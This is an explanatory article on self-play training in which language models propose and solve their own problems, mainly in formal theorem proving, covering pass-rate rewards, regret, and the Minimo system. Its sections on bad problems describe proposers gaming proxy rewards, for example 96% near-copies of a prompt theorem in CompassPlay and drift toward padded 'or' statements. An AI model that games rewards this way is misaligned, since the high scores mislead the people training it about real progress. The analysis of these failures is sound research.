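# Self-proposed problems in self-play theorem proving and reasoning systems

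## How a system sets and solves its own problems

In self-play with self-proposed problems, an AI system trains on exercises it writes itself. A proposer invents a problem, a solver attempts it, and a checker, usually an ordinary program, decides whether each attempt is correct. The proposer and solver are roles played by language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Both keep changing during training, the solver by practising on the problems and the proposer by earning rewards for problems that looked worth practising on. Researchers have built such systems for formal mathematics, programming and reasoning in ordinary language.

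For example, the proposer might receive a theorem that the solver has already proved, such as $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. It then writes a variation, such as $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ for every such $x$ and every whole number $n \ge 1$. (Both statements come from a sample of system output in *STP*, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, by Dong and Ma (2025).) The solver attempts eight separate proofs of the new statement, the number used per problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026). If the checker accepts three of them, the pass rate, or share of successful attempts, is 3/8. The solver then trains on the three correct proofs, which makes similar proofs more probable. The proposer earns a reward because the problem was neither too hard nor too easy for the solver, and its own training makes similar statements more probable.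 Most designs would give the proposer no reward if all eight attempts had failed or all eight had succeeded.

Real systems work on thousands of statements at once. Bailey and colleagues began with 3,323 target problems, which came from outside the loop and were the ones the system was ultimately meant to solve. In each round, the proposer wrote one new statement for every unsolved target, and the solver made eight attempts at each problem. The main run lasted more than 200 rounds.

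Papers on theorem proving usually call the proposer a conjecturer and the solver a prover. Other papers call the proposer a challenger, and the checker is often called a verifier. The proposer and solver can be one model under two prompts, as in STP, or two models that start out identical and then train separately, as in the system of Bailey and colleagues.

### Models, rewards and checkers

A language model uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to compute how probable each fragment (a word or part of a word) is as the continuation of a text. It writes by drawing a fragment according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Because the draws are random, eight attempts at the same problem come out different. Developers first set the parameters through pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually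 adjust the parameters to give higher probability to the fragments that actually came next. For *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained a 774-million-parameter model on 300 billion fragments of web text, then on 72 billion fragments of a more mathematical mix, before training it on formal proofs.

Pretraining matters for the proposer as much as for the solver. A pretrained proposer writes statements that resemble human ones, at least at the start, because human writing shaped its parameters. (Minimo, a system that starts from random parameters and a list of axioms, is an exception.)

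Pretraining teaches imitation. Reinforcement learning instead scores what the model writes and raises the probability of whatever scored well. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, distinguishes two sorts of judge: a model that has learned human preferences, and a plain program, such as a unit test or an exact comparison of answers. The second sort gives what the field calls a verifiable reward. In the simplest version the parameters move in the direction

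$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v(y_i)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the attempts, $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the solver assigned to an attempt, and $v(y_i)$ is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. (Practical versions also correct for length.) A rejected attempt adds nothing to this sum.

Many current methods instead score each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. They subtract the group's average from $v(y_i)$ and divide by the group's standard deviation. With three successes in eight attempts, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct proof gets a weight of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

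In formal mathematics the checker is a proof assistant, a program that reads statements and proofs in an exact language and verifies every step. Lean and Isabelle are the two that matter most here. The starting theorem of the example looks like this in Lean, with the proof after the `:=` sign:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by nlinarith [h.1]
```

The proposer writes only the part before `:=` because Lean can check any proof of any well-formed statement. This is a large part of why theorem proving suits the method.

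A proof that Lean accepts is correct, but if Lean rejects all eight attempts, the statement may be false, it may be true but too hard for the solver, or the proofs may have exceeded the time limit (200 seconds in both of the Lean systems above).

### Why a fixed set of problems runs dry

An older method, expert iteration, needs no proposer because it works from a fixed list of statements. It samples proofs from the model, keeps those the checker accepts, trains the model further on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. Polu and colleagues ran eight such rounds on about 25,000 theorems from Lean's main library. The share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

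Once the model has proved the statements it can, the rest of the list yields almost no correct proofs, a problem researchers call sparse reward. Dong and Ma measured this in an experiment with Isabelle, after the system had proved 11.4% of its training statements. Of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. Fine-tuning on 131 proofs barely changes the model, so the next round goes no better. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47% of the statements that the system's own proposer wrote.

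Part of that stall came from faulty training statements. Software had translated them from ordinary mathematical prose, and some became unprovable. Dong and Ma inspected 20 unproved statements from the Lean version by hand and judged 13 to be impossible, often because an assumption was missing. They therefore estimated that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the list. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. Bad statements may make up more than half of what expert iteration left unproved, but even on the lowest estimate, about a quarter of the list was provable and remained unproved.

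Before language models dominated the field, *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) described how a prover can stop improving on a fixed set of problems. Its example is a prover that trains on 100 theorems from an archive of formal proofs and on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which was unproved at the time. The prover would learn to prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because no small change to it would bring it detectably closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture, and training would have no progress to select for.

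In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never found a correct path, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it. Three more elaborate methods that should have coped better with scarce reward also failed. When smaller stars, with five branches of five nodes each, made up half of the training set, the model learned to solve those and then the large ones, using the same algorithm that had failed before.

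But only some easier problems helped. When the training set included two-branch stars, the model often explored two branches and then stopped, which is not enough when there are ten. When it included stars with branches only two nodes long, the model learned to look the answer up in the list of edges and never learned to search. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set and made no progress on the hard half. This is one small model on one artificial task, and the experimenters chose the easier problems themselves. Still, it suggests that a proposer has to find problems that are easier than the target and whose solutions carry over to it.

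Google DeepMind and academic groups, several of them at Stanford, are working on systems that set their own problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, generates millions of variants of a hard problem and trains on them while trying to solve it. One motive for this work is that human-written training material is running short, as Yu, Mou and colleagues argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026). The other is that a model might keep learning beyond what human-written material can teach it, which Dong and Ma think is unlikely if the model only works on a fixed list of problems.

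### What Go has and mathematics lacks

The word "self-play" comes from board games, where the idea has been very successful. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of Go and started by playing random moves. After eight hours of training, it outperformed AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program.

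In AlphaZero's self-play, the rules of the game fixed the starting position and the legal moves, and determined whether each finished game was a win, a draw or a loss. Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the games got harder as it improved, and nobody had to judge whether a particular game of Go was worth playing.

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that the rules of a formal system determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statement to prove. Polu and colleagues had earlier described a related problem for the solver. A prover has a set of statements and no opponent, so if a statement is too hard, nothing in the set-up produces an easier one to try first. They thought self-play in games was useful mainly because it provided a sequence of exercises without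 human help. For their prover, they used statements from a generator program and others that people had collected by hand. A proposer that learns is an attempt to supply such exercises automatically.

The proposer resembles an opponent only in that it is rewarded for problems that give the solver trouble. If it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could earn the reward every time by writing false statements, so most designs give it no reward when every attempt fails. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, accordingly treat the two roles as cooperating, whereas most earlier theory of self-play dealt with adversaries.

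Chen and Li model the space of theorems as a network in which neighbouring theorems are about equally hard for any prover. If the network is well connected and a few assumptions about training hold, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They acknowledge that this is not enough, because the growing collection could consist of closely related theorems of little importance, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. In Go, the goal is to beat an opponent, however inelegantly. Theorem proving has no opponent, and the proposer's reward is only a proxy for a problem's value, so a problem of little value can still earn it.

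### Three kinds of bad problem

A *trivial* problem is one the solver already solves almost every time, such as $2 + 2 = 4$ for any trained prover. Triviality depends on the solver and can change during training. A statement with a pass rate of 3/8 today may be trivial fifty rounds later. Yu and colleagues describe proposers that gradually shift toward problems the solver has already mastered, so pass rates look good while the gains shrink.

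A *degenerate* problem earns the proposer a reward through a feature unrelated to the ability the training is meant to build. In *CompassPlay* (2026), for example, the proposer received a theorem in its prompt, and its reward was high when training on the new problem would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on that theorem. The easiest way to earn a high reward is to repeat the theorem with a superficial change, like rewriting $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ as $1 + y^2 \le (1+y)^2$. By the 75th round, 96% of the problems eligible for reward were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. These problems were not trivial to solve, because the system only considered problems on which some attempts had failed.

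An *idiosyncratic* problem is valid and hard for this particular solver but has no use or interest outside the training loop. One of the statements that Dong and Ma print comes close: for whole numbers $x$ and $n$, with $n$ greater than 1, the remainder of $x^n - 1$ on division by $x - 1$ is at most 1. This is true but strangely loose, since the remainder is always 0, which is a familiar fact. Dong and Ma call the statement "somewhat unusual" and doubt that any dataset would include it. They add, reasonably, that it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory. A problem can be worthless as mathematics and still be decent practice, so being idiosyncratic is a less serious fault than being degenerate.

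The parts of such a system that could rule out these three cases are its reward, its checker and its admission filter (a rule that decides which proposed problems enter the training data). The checker alone rules out none of them, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whether of $2 + 2 = 4$, the renamed copy or the loose bound. *CompassPlay* notes that a correct solution does not establish that training on the problem would help. A filter that compares texts can catch the copy but not the loose bound. Most systems therefore rely mainly on the proposer's reward, which most of them compute from the pass rate.

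## Learnable difficulty as a reward

Ideally, the proposer's reward would measure how much the solver improves by practising on a problem, but this can't be determined from the problem alone. The pass rate is a substitute that takes little extra computation, since the solver has to attempt the problem anyway. Researchers working on curiosity in robots faced the same difficulty long before language models wrote theorems, and today's rewards still use several of their solutions.

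### From learning progress to intermediate difficulty

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes early curious machines that had one model to predict the consequences of an action and a second to predict the first one's errors. The simplest rule sends the machine wherever the expected error is largest. This fails when part of the environment is too complex for the machine to learn, because the error there never falls. In the 2000s, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed rewarding learning progress instead, which is the rate at which the error shrinks. A blank wall offers no progress because there is no error to reduce, and television static offers none because the error can't be reduced. Similarly, a theorem prover would earn no reward for $2+2=4$, which it can already prove, or for an unprovable statement, which it can't learn to prove.

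Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, applied a stricter test to tasks that a program invents for itself. The program searches for a new task together with a modification of its solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver cannot do the task, the modified solver can, and the modified solver can still do every task accepted earlier. Copying an input to an output can qualify at the start, but not once the solver has learned to copy. The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so it tends to pick simple tasks just beyond the solver's current ability. The drawback is that, as Schmidhuber expects, the program will often spend most of its time confirming that a modification has not destroyed an old skill.

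Later designs rewarded signs that the solver was likely to improve. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice moves through an environment for $t_A$ steps and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did (or, if the environment can start afresh, repeat it), which takes $t_B$ steps. The rewards are

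$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Suppose an episode lasts at most 30 steps. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob fails, Bob's time counts as the remaining 25 and Alice earns $20\gamma$. If Alice takes 12 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only $6\gamma$, and if Bob is as quick as Alice was, nothing. Alice does best with the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

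In a corridor of 25 positions, a randomly moving Alice helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never produced a long walk. The trained Alice set longer walks as Bob improved. Bob's task is also known to be possible, because Alice has just carried it out and the environment allows Bob to reverse or repeat it. A theorem proposer that writes a statement without a proof doesn't guarantee that the statement can be proved.

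*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the pass rate itself to choose goals. A simulated four-legged robot practised reaching positions on a floor, and a generator network learned to propose positions that the robot reached between 10% and 90% of the time. The robot rarely got a reward to learn from below that range and had little left to learn above it. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave essentially the same result.

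Florensa and colleagues say their method assumes that practice on enough goals in one area helps the robot with the other goals there and gives it occasional success just outside that area. This is reasonable when the goals are positions on a floor, since reaching two nearby spots takes nearly the same movements. But two mathematical statements that differ by one symbol can need unrelated proofs, or one of them can be false.

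### Regret

Another approach compares the solver with a better one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAIRED, a method in which one program designs mazes and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to get through them. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates the protagonist's *regret*, the gap between what it achieved and what was achievable. A designer rewarded simply for low protagonist scores would build mazes with no route to the goal. Under PAIRED, those mazes earn the designer nothing because both agents fail.

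To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both agents try each maze several times, and subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. Now suppose that scores are 0 or 1 and that one model plays both parts with the same $n$ attempts, of which $k$ succeed. The best score is 1 if anything succeeded, and the average is $k/n$, so the estimated regret is

$$\mathbf{1}[k \ge 1] - \frac{k}{n}.$$

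In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) use this formula to choose difficulty settings for programs that generate puzzles. The formula is identical to the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, a well-known self-play system.

Computing true regret requires comparing the agent with the best possible one, which is rarely available. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates of regret on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. One estimate was unrelated to whether the robot solved a level only some of the time, and it rose slightly with the success rate. The other was weakly related to this, but so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the robot had mastered. They replaced both with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and the resulting method beat existing ones on four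 sets of navigation tasks.

### The formulas side by side

Current self-play systems use different functions of the pass rate $p$. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which poses programming tasks, rewards the proposer with $1-p$, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which poses questions in ordinary language, uses $1-2\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert$, which rises linearly to a peak at $p=\tfrac12$ and then falls linearly. R-Zero has no checker, so its $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the solver's most frequent answer. STP (Dong and Ma) trains the proposer on statements with $0 < p \le \tfrac14$ that also pass some filters on form and topic.

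Take one problem that the solver gets right one time in eight and another that it gets right half the time.

| Rule | Value at $p=1/8$ | Value at $p=1/2$ | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: $1-p$, zero at both ends | 0.875 | 0.5 | the harder problem |
| R-Zero: $1-2\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert$ | 0.25 | 1 | the easier problem |
| STP: $0<p\le\tfrac14$ | selected | rejected | the harder problem |
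| Variance: $p(1-p)$ | 0.109 | 0.25 | the easier problem |

All four rules supposedly favour problems of suitable difficulty, yet they differ on which of these two should rank higher. Variants differ further. Bailey and colleagues use $1-p$ but give zero to the 30% of problems with the highest pass rates in the current batch, so whether a problem with a pass rate of one half earns anything depends on what else the proposer wrote in that round. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, keep R-Zero's reward for difficulty and train the solver only on problems with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. That range does not overlap with the one STP uses for its proposer, although STP's solver trains on correct proofs of any problem with a pass rate below one half.

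The rules differ because they measure different quantities. $1-p$ is the room left for improvement, which is largest when the solver almost always fails. Multiplying it by $p$ accounts for how often the solver finds a correct attempt to learn from, so Rutherford and colleagues interpret the product $p(1-p)$ as expected improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

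*LearnAlign* (2025) describes $p(1-p)$ as the unique smooth, symmetric, single-peaked function that vanishes at $p=1$ and agrees with a standard measure of statistical information. Since $\sin(\pi p)$ has the same general shape, the uniqueness claim depends entirely on the information measure, which in turn depends on how one models the solver.

### What a handful of attempts does

No system knows the true $p$. It sees $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, and for Absolute Zero's rule this makes a large difference. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$ and the average of $k/n$ is $p$. The expected reward is therefore

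$$1-(1-p)^n-p.$$

Its slope is $n(1-p)^{n-1}-1$, which is zero at

$$p^{*}=1-n^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

With 8 attempts, the number Bailey and colleagues use, the peak is at about 0.26. With 32, as in STP, it would be at about 0.11. The peak moves towards zero as $n$ grows.

The number of attempts therefore also affects the difficulty of the proposed problems. Raising it from 8 to 32 makes the measured pass rates more accurate, but it also pushes the proposer towards problems less than half as likely to be solved in a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. The formula itself is highest at a single success in $n$ attempts, but sampling shifts the peak of the expected reward back towards moderate difficulty.

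The expected rewards of the two problems in the table also become much closer. With 8 attempts, the expected reward is 0.53 for the problem solved one time in eight and 0.50 for the one solved half the time. All eight attempts at the harder problem fail in about a third of cases, and the reward is then zero.

Luck affects the reward most for very hard statements. If the solver proves a statement on average once in a hundred attempts, it has about an 8% chance of proving it at least once in eight attempts. When it does, the statement almost always receives 0.875, the highest possible reward. A proposer that writes many nearly impossible statements will therefore receive the highest reward for some of them.

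STP's window has the same weakness. With 32 attempts, a statement qualifies 97% of the time if its true pass rate is 1/8, 59% of the time if it is 1/4, and still 27% of the time if it is only 1/100.

The variance rule, by contrast, has an average over samples of $\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(1-p)$, which is slightly too low but still peaks at one half. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, a method for choosing training questions, mention the standard correction of multiplying by $n/(n-1)$.

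### The argument from pass rate to learning

The argument for these rewards is roughly that the solver learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, that what it learns from such a problem makes it better at that problem, and that this improvement carries over to other problems. By this reasoning, a proposer should write problems with intermediate pass rates.

The claim about the two extremes holds for methods that score each attempt against the group average, but only within one round of training. A solver that fails to prove a statement in eight attempts may succeed in a later round because it has improved on other problems.

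How much the solver learns in between is less clear. Foster and colleagues start from the fact that a small training step improves the average score by an amount roughly proportional to $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$, the squared size of the gradient (the direction and strength of the parameter change). They then show, assuming that certain quantities are uncorrelated, that

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \;\le\; G\cdot p(1-p),$$

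where $G$ measures how sensitive the probability of the written answer is to the parameters. This is an upper limit. A problem with a tiny $p(1-p)$ cannot teach much in one step, but one with a large $p(1-p)$ may still teach nothing. The paper's conclusion, that prioritising $p(1-p)$ *maximises* expected improvement, is stronger than its theorem.

The limit also depends on the training method. Foster and colleagues show that dividing each score by the group's standard deviation removes the dependence on $p(1-p)$. Faro and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation instead, so that every problem with mixed results produces an update of the same size.

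*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides scores by the standard deviation and still gets a peak at one half, because it measures their average absolute value, which is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a problem solved with probability $p$. By that measure, a problem solved one time in eight counts 0.66 times as much as one solved half the time, compared with 0.44 under plain variance. A preference for $p=1/2$ therefore comes partly from how one scales the update and measures its size.

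The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Foster and colleagues sampled four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. Across five combinations of algorithm and question set, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, including from 22.8% to 24.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

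Faro and colleagues report a much larger effect over long runs. On one family of dice puzzles, their method scored 71.8, while methods using a fixed pool of problems levelled off at 33.3. The gain comes partly from choosing puzzles well and partly from having an endless supply of new ones.

In both cases, though, people had already chosen the kind of problem the solver would see. The questions in MATH come from competitions and have answer keys, and the puzzle programs can only produce well-formed puzzles with checkable answers. The pass rate was used only to select among problems that were already sound. A proposer in self-play can write anything, and its training favors whatever scores well, including problems whose high scores don't reflect their value for training the solver. The good results for selection are therefore weak evidence for using the pass rate as a proposer's reward.

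Even when difficulty is used only to select problems, learning to solve them may not make a model better at others. Foster and colleagues found many questions with high $p(1-p)$ for a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, but further training on them barely improved the model. In another experiment, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes intermediate difficulty as a proxy based on the intuition that short-term progress will eventually add up to long-term improvement.

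### Four problems at one in four

Suppose a solver succeeds on each of the following problems in a quarter of its attempts.

The first problem is to prove that the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is always a perfect square. Direct induction, which derives each case from the one before, fails because knowing that the sum so far is some square does not show that adding the next odd number gives another. The proof works once the solver makes the stronger claim that the sum is exactly $n^2$, which it thinks of in one attempt out of four. Strengthening a claim to make an induction work is useful throughout mathematics, so this is the kind of problem the reward is meant to favor.

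The next problem is to multiply two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator. The usual method needs 144 single-digit multiplications. A solver that gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, gets all 144 right about 23% of the time, so the problem looks about as hard as the induction. Practice may make the solver more careful, which could help in other long calculations, but it mostly teaches a skill that any computer already has.

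Another problem joins four complicated inequalities with "or" and asks for a proof that at least one holds. Three are false and the fourth is $x^2\ge 0$ in disguise. The solver has to commit to one, cannot easily tell them apart, and picks the right one a quarter of the time. All of the difficulty comes from padding. (Bailey and colleagues saw a proposer drift towards long "or" statements when nothing but the pass rate held it back.)

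Finally, suppose a word problem's correct answer is 18 but its answer key lists 16. The solver answers 18 three times out of four and 16 the rest of the time. Training then rewards the wrong answer, and the update is as large as it would be with a correct key but makes the solver worse. A proof assistant rules this case out, but it can occur in a system without a checker.

If the pass rate $p$ is 1/4 for all four problems, Absolute Zero's rule gives each a reward of 0.75, R-Zero's gives each 0.5, STP's window admits them all, and the variance is 0.1875 for each. No other function of $p$ can distinguish them either, because their pass rates are equal.

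Foster and colleagues acknowledge this with an even simpler example, the question "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" A solver that guesses is right half the time, so the question gets the highest possible variance score even though there is nothing to learn from it. They add that $p(1-p)$ does not measure whether a question is worth learning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train a model that uses tools on images, likewise calls uncertainty alone "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning to use the tools.

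### Measuring progress instead

One option is to reward the proposer for learning progress, measured by how much the solver improves on a problem after training on it. This would remove the incentive to ask the solver to guess a fair coin flip, since practice can't improve its guesses.

Measuring the solver's progress does not fix the remaining cases if the solver is tested on the same problem it trained on. It really would improve at the long multiplication and at picking the right inequality. On the word problem, it would answer 16 more and more often, which would score as excellent progress against the faulty key. The test has to use other problems that have reliable answers and that someone has chosen because they matter.

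Such a test takes a very large number of attempts. Suppose practice on one new problem raises the average pass rate on an outside test set by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be a lot for a single problem. If the solver gets about half of the test attempts right, distinguishing that gain from chance (at two standard errors) takes around two million attempts before the update and as many after it. The measurement before the update can be used for every problem in the round, but the one after it has to be repeated for each problem. By contrast, estimating the solver's pass rate on a problem takes 8 or 32 attempts. Dong and Ma generated 241 million proofs in their entire Lean run, enough to test about 120 of the 3.6 million problems their proposer wrote.

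Measuring the effect of a whole batch of problems takes less compute than measuring each problem separately. Some recent systems do this with real problems as the test, but the result doesn't show which problems in the batch helped. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* considers measuring the effect directly but rejects this because repeated evaluation takes too much compute. It uses the size of the update instead, which again leads to a function of the pass rate. The reward in *CompassPlay* also avoids a retest, but it led to near-copies of the theorem in the prompt.

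## Conjectures generated from axioms alone

Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, has no pretraining that could make its problems resemble human ones. It is a single small language model with about 8.45 million randomly initialized parameters. It is given the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, but no theorems, proofs or list of problems. The same model proposes and solves problems, and it trains on what it proves.

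### Statements that always make sense

Minimo uses types to keep a random model from writing gibberish. A type is a label for the kind of thing a symbol stands for. In arithmetic, `z` (zero) is a number, `s` (successor, or "plus one") turns a number into a number, `+` turns two numbers into a number, and `=` turns two objects of the same type into a proposition, which is something one can try to prove. Before the model writes each fragment, a program parses the unfinished text, works out which type must come next, and restricts the model to a list of continuations that fit.

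Suppose it has to write a proposition and opens with `=`. It now needs two objects of the same type, say numbers. For the first it may write `z`, or apply `s`, `+` or `*` to further numbers. If it chooses `+`, it has to supply two more numbers, and so on until nothing is missing. One possible result is

```
(= (+ (s (s z)) (s z)) z)
```

which is $2+1=0$. Since this process could go on forever, Poesia and colleagues discard any conjecture that is still unfinished after 150 fragments. This happens less than 10% of the time.

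Every conjecture is well-formed by construction, even in the first round, but it may be false, as the example shows. At the start, Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures.

### Finding proofs and grading them

Minimo searches for a proof by building a tree. The conjecture is at the root, and each branch is a step that the proof system, Peano, allows at that point, such as introducing an assumption, applying an axiom or rewriting with an equation. The allowed steps form a finite list, so the model only has to assign each one a probability rather than write the step itself. It also estimates how promising each position is. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used for Go, then uses both estimates to concentrate on the most promising branches.

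If the search finds a proof, Minimo grades the conjecture by how improbable the model considered that proof:

$$\log \pi(\text{proof}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the $t$-th step and $s_t$ is the position before it. A lower value means a harder conjecture, and Poesia and colleagues confirmed that proofs with low values generally take the search longer to find. A single proof gives a graded score, whereas a pass rate needs several attempts. But no term in the sum can be positive, so an additional step never makes a proof count as easier.

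Minimo then ranks the proofs by probability. It labels the conjectures with the least probable 10% of proofs "hard", the next 40% "easy" and the most probable 50% "trivial". The proposer learns to write conjectures with a given label, and Minimo uses this to steer it towards hard ones in the next round. The labels only compare conjectures within the same batch, so some would still count as hard even if every proof in the batch took two steps.

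### Getting theorems out of failed searches

In the first rounds, most proof searches fail and would give the model nothing to learn from. Minimo uses hindsight relabelling, a method from robot learning, to learn from them anyway. If a robot tries to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to another, the attempt is still an example of how to reach the second spot, so the robot can train as if that had been the goal.

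Minimo might search for a proof of the false conjecture $2+1=0$ by trying out the axioms. The axiom $n+s(m)=s(n+m)$ gives $2+1=s(2+0)$, and the axiom $n+0=n$ gives $2+0=2$. Substituting the second result into the first gives $2+1=s(2)$, which is $2+1=3$. These steps don't help prove the original conjecture, but they are a complete proof of a true statement. Minimo replaces the goal with $2+1=3$ and treats the path as a success.

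Minimo looks for places in the search tree where a step derived a new fact, and follows the path back up to the last step that changed the goal. It deletes steps that the new proof doesn't need and keeps only statements it hasn't encountered before, because facts like $0=0$ would otherwise dominate the training data. One search can yield hundreds of new theorems. The solver trains on their proofs, and the proposer trains on their statements, each labeled with its difficulty.

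### What five rounds produced

In each run, Minimo went through five rounds of 200 conjectures, with up to 1,000 expansions of the search tree per conjecture. A run therefore posed only 1,000 conjectures, compared with the 3.6 million that Dong and Ma's proposer wrote. Proofs of the proposer's own conjectures, leaving out relabelled ones, grew longer in all three subjects:

| Subject | Average steps, early to late | Longest proof, early to late |
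|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |

The solver also improved, generally giving a higher probability to the proofs of new conjectures after each round, though the gains shrank towards the end.

Without relabelling, the provable conjectures became easy for the current solver in all three subjects and stayed that way. Poesia and colleagues think this is because a failed search then gave the proposer no information except that time had run out. In arithmetic without relabelling, the share of conjectures that Minimo proved rose sharply. This rise was a symptom of collapse, because the proposer was mostly adding new combinations of assumptions that the proofs didn't need, often to the conclusion $0=0$. With relabelling, the share held steady and then fell, even though the solver kept improving.

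Poesia and colleagues tested whether this progress carried over to problems that people care about, using two outside problem sets and allowing 2,000 expansions per problem. One set contained theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* (they give the number as 35 but list 30), and the other contained ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write formal proofs. Minimo's success rate rose on both as training went on. It proved four of Kleene's theorems, including the transitivity of "if and only if", only after the last round.

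A model trained only on its own conjectures learned to do a real, if elementary, induction. The best evidence is the level $s(n)+m=s(n+m)$, which only the final arithmetic model solved. The proof needs induction on $m$ (induction on $n$ doesn't work) and a chain of rewrites. Minimo used 12 steps for the inductive part, while a human-written proof uses 7. Some of the other levels are much easier, and one is just $xy+z=xy+z$.

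### If P, then P

The conjectures themselves are less impressive. In group theory, $e$ is the identity element, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged, and $g^{-1}$ is the inverse of $g$. Early conjectures included $e=e$. In the last round, the one with the longest proof was that for every $g$,

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

A person can prove this by removing every unnecessary $e$. The left side of the conclusion simplifies to $e$ and the right side to $(g^{-1})^2$, which gives the assumption, $e=(g^{-1})^2$. The theorem has the form "if P, then P", obscured by four extra copies of $e$. It doesn't depend on inverses either, since any element $x$ could replace $(g^{-1})^2$.

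Minimo's proof took nine steps, while the average for hard conjectures late in training was about six. Suppose the model gave each correct step a probability of 0.8. A two-step proof would then have a probability of 0.64 and a nine-step proof only 0.13, so the nine-step proof would rank as harder even though no single step is difficult. A person treats "cross out every $e$" as one move, but Minimo has to apply the axiom $ex=x$ and rewrite the results one step at a time. Putting another $e$ in front would make the proof longer without requiring a new idea.

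This conjecture is idiosyncratic, but it may still have been useful practice, since the induction proof above is also mostly rewriting. Poesia and colleagues didn't test which conjectures caused the gains on the outside problems.

### Why harder came to mean longer

Poesia and colleagues trace these conjectures to Minimo's fixed library. The model gets better at choosing proof steps, but its library of facts and definitions never grows. It can't cite theorems it proved in earlier rounds, so every proof has to start from the axioms.

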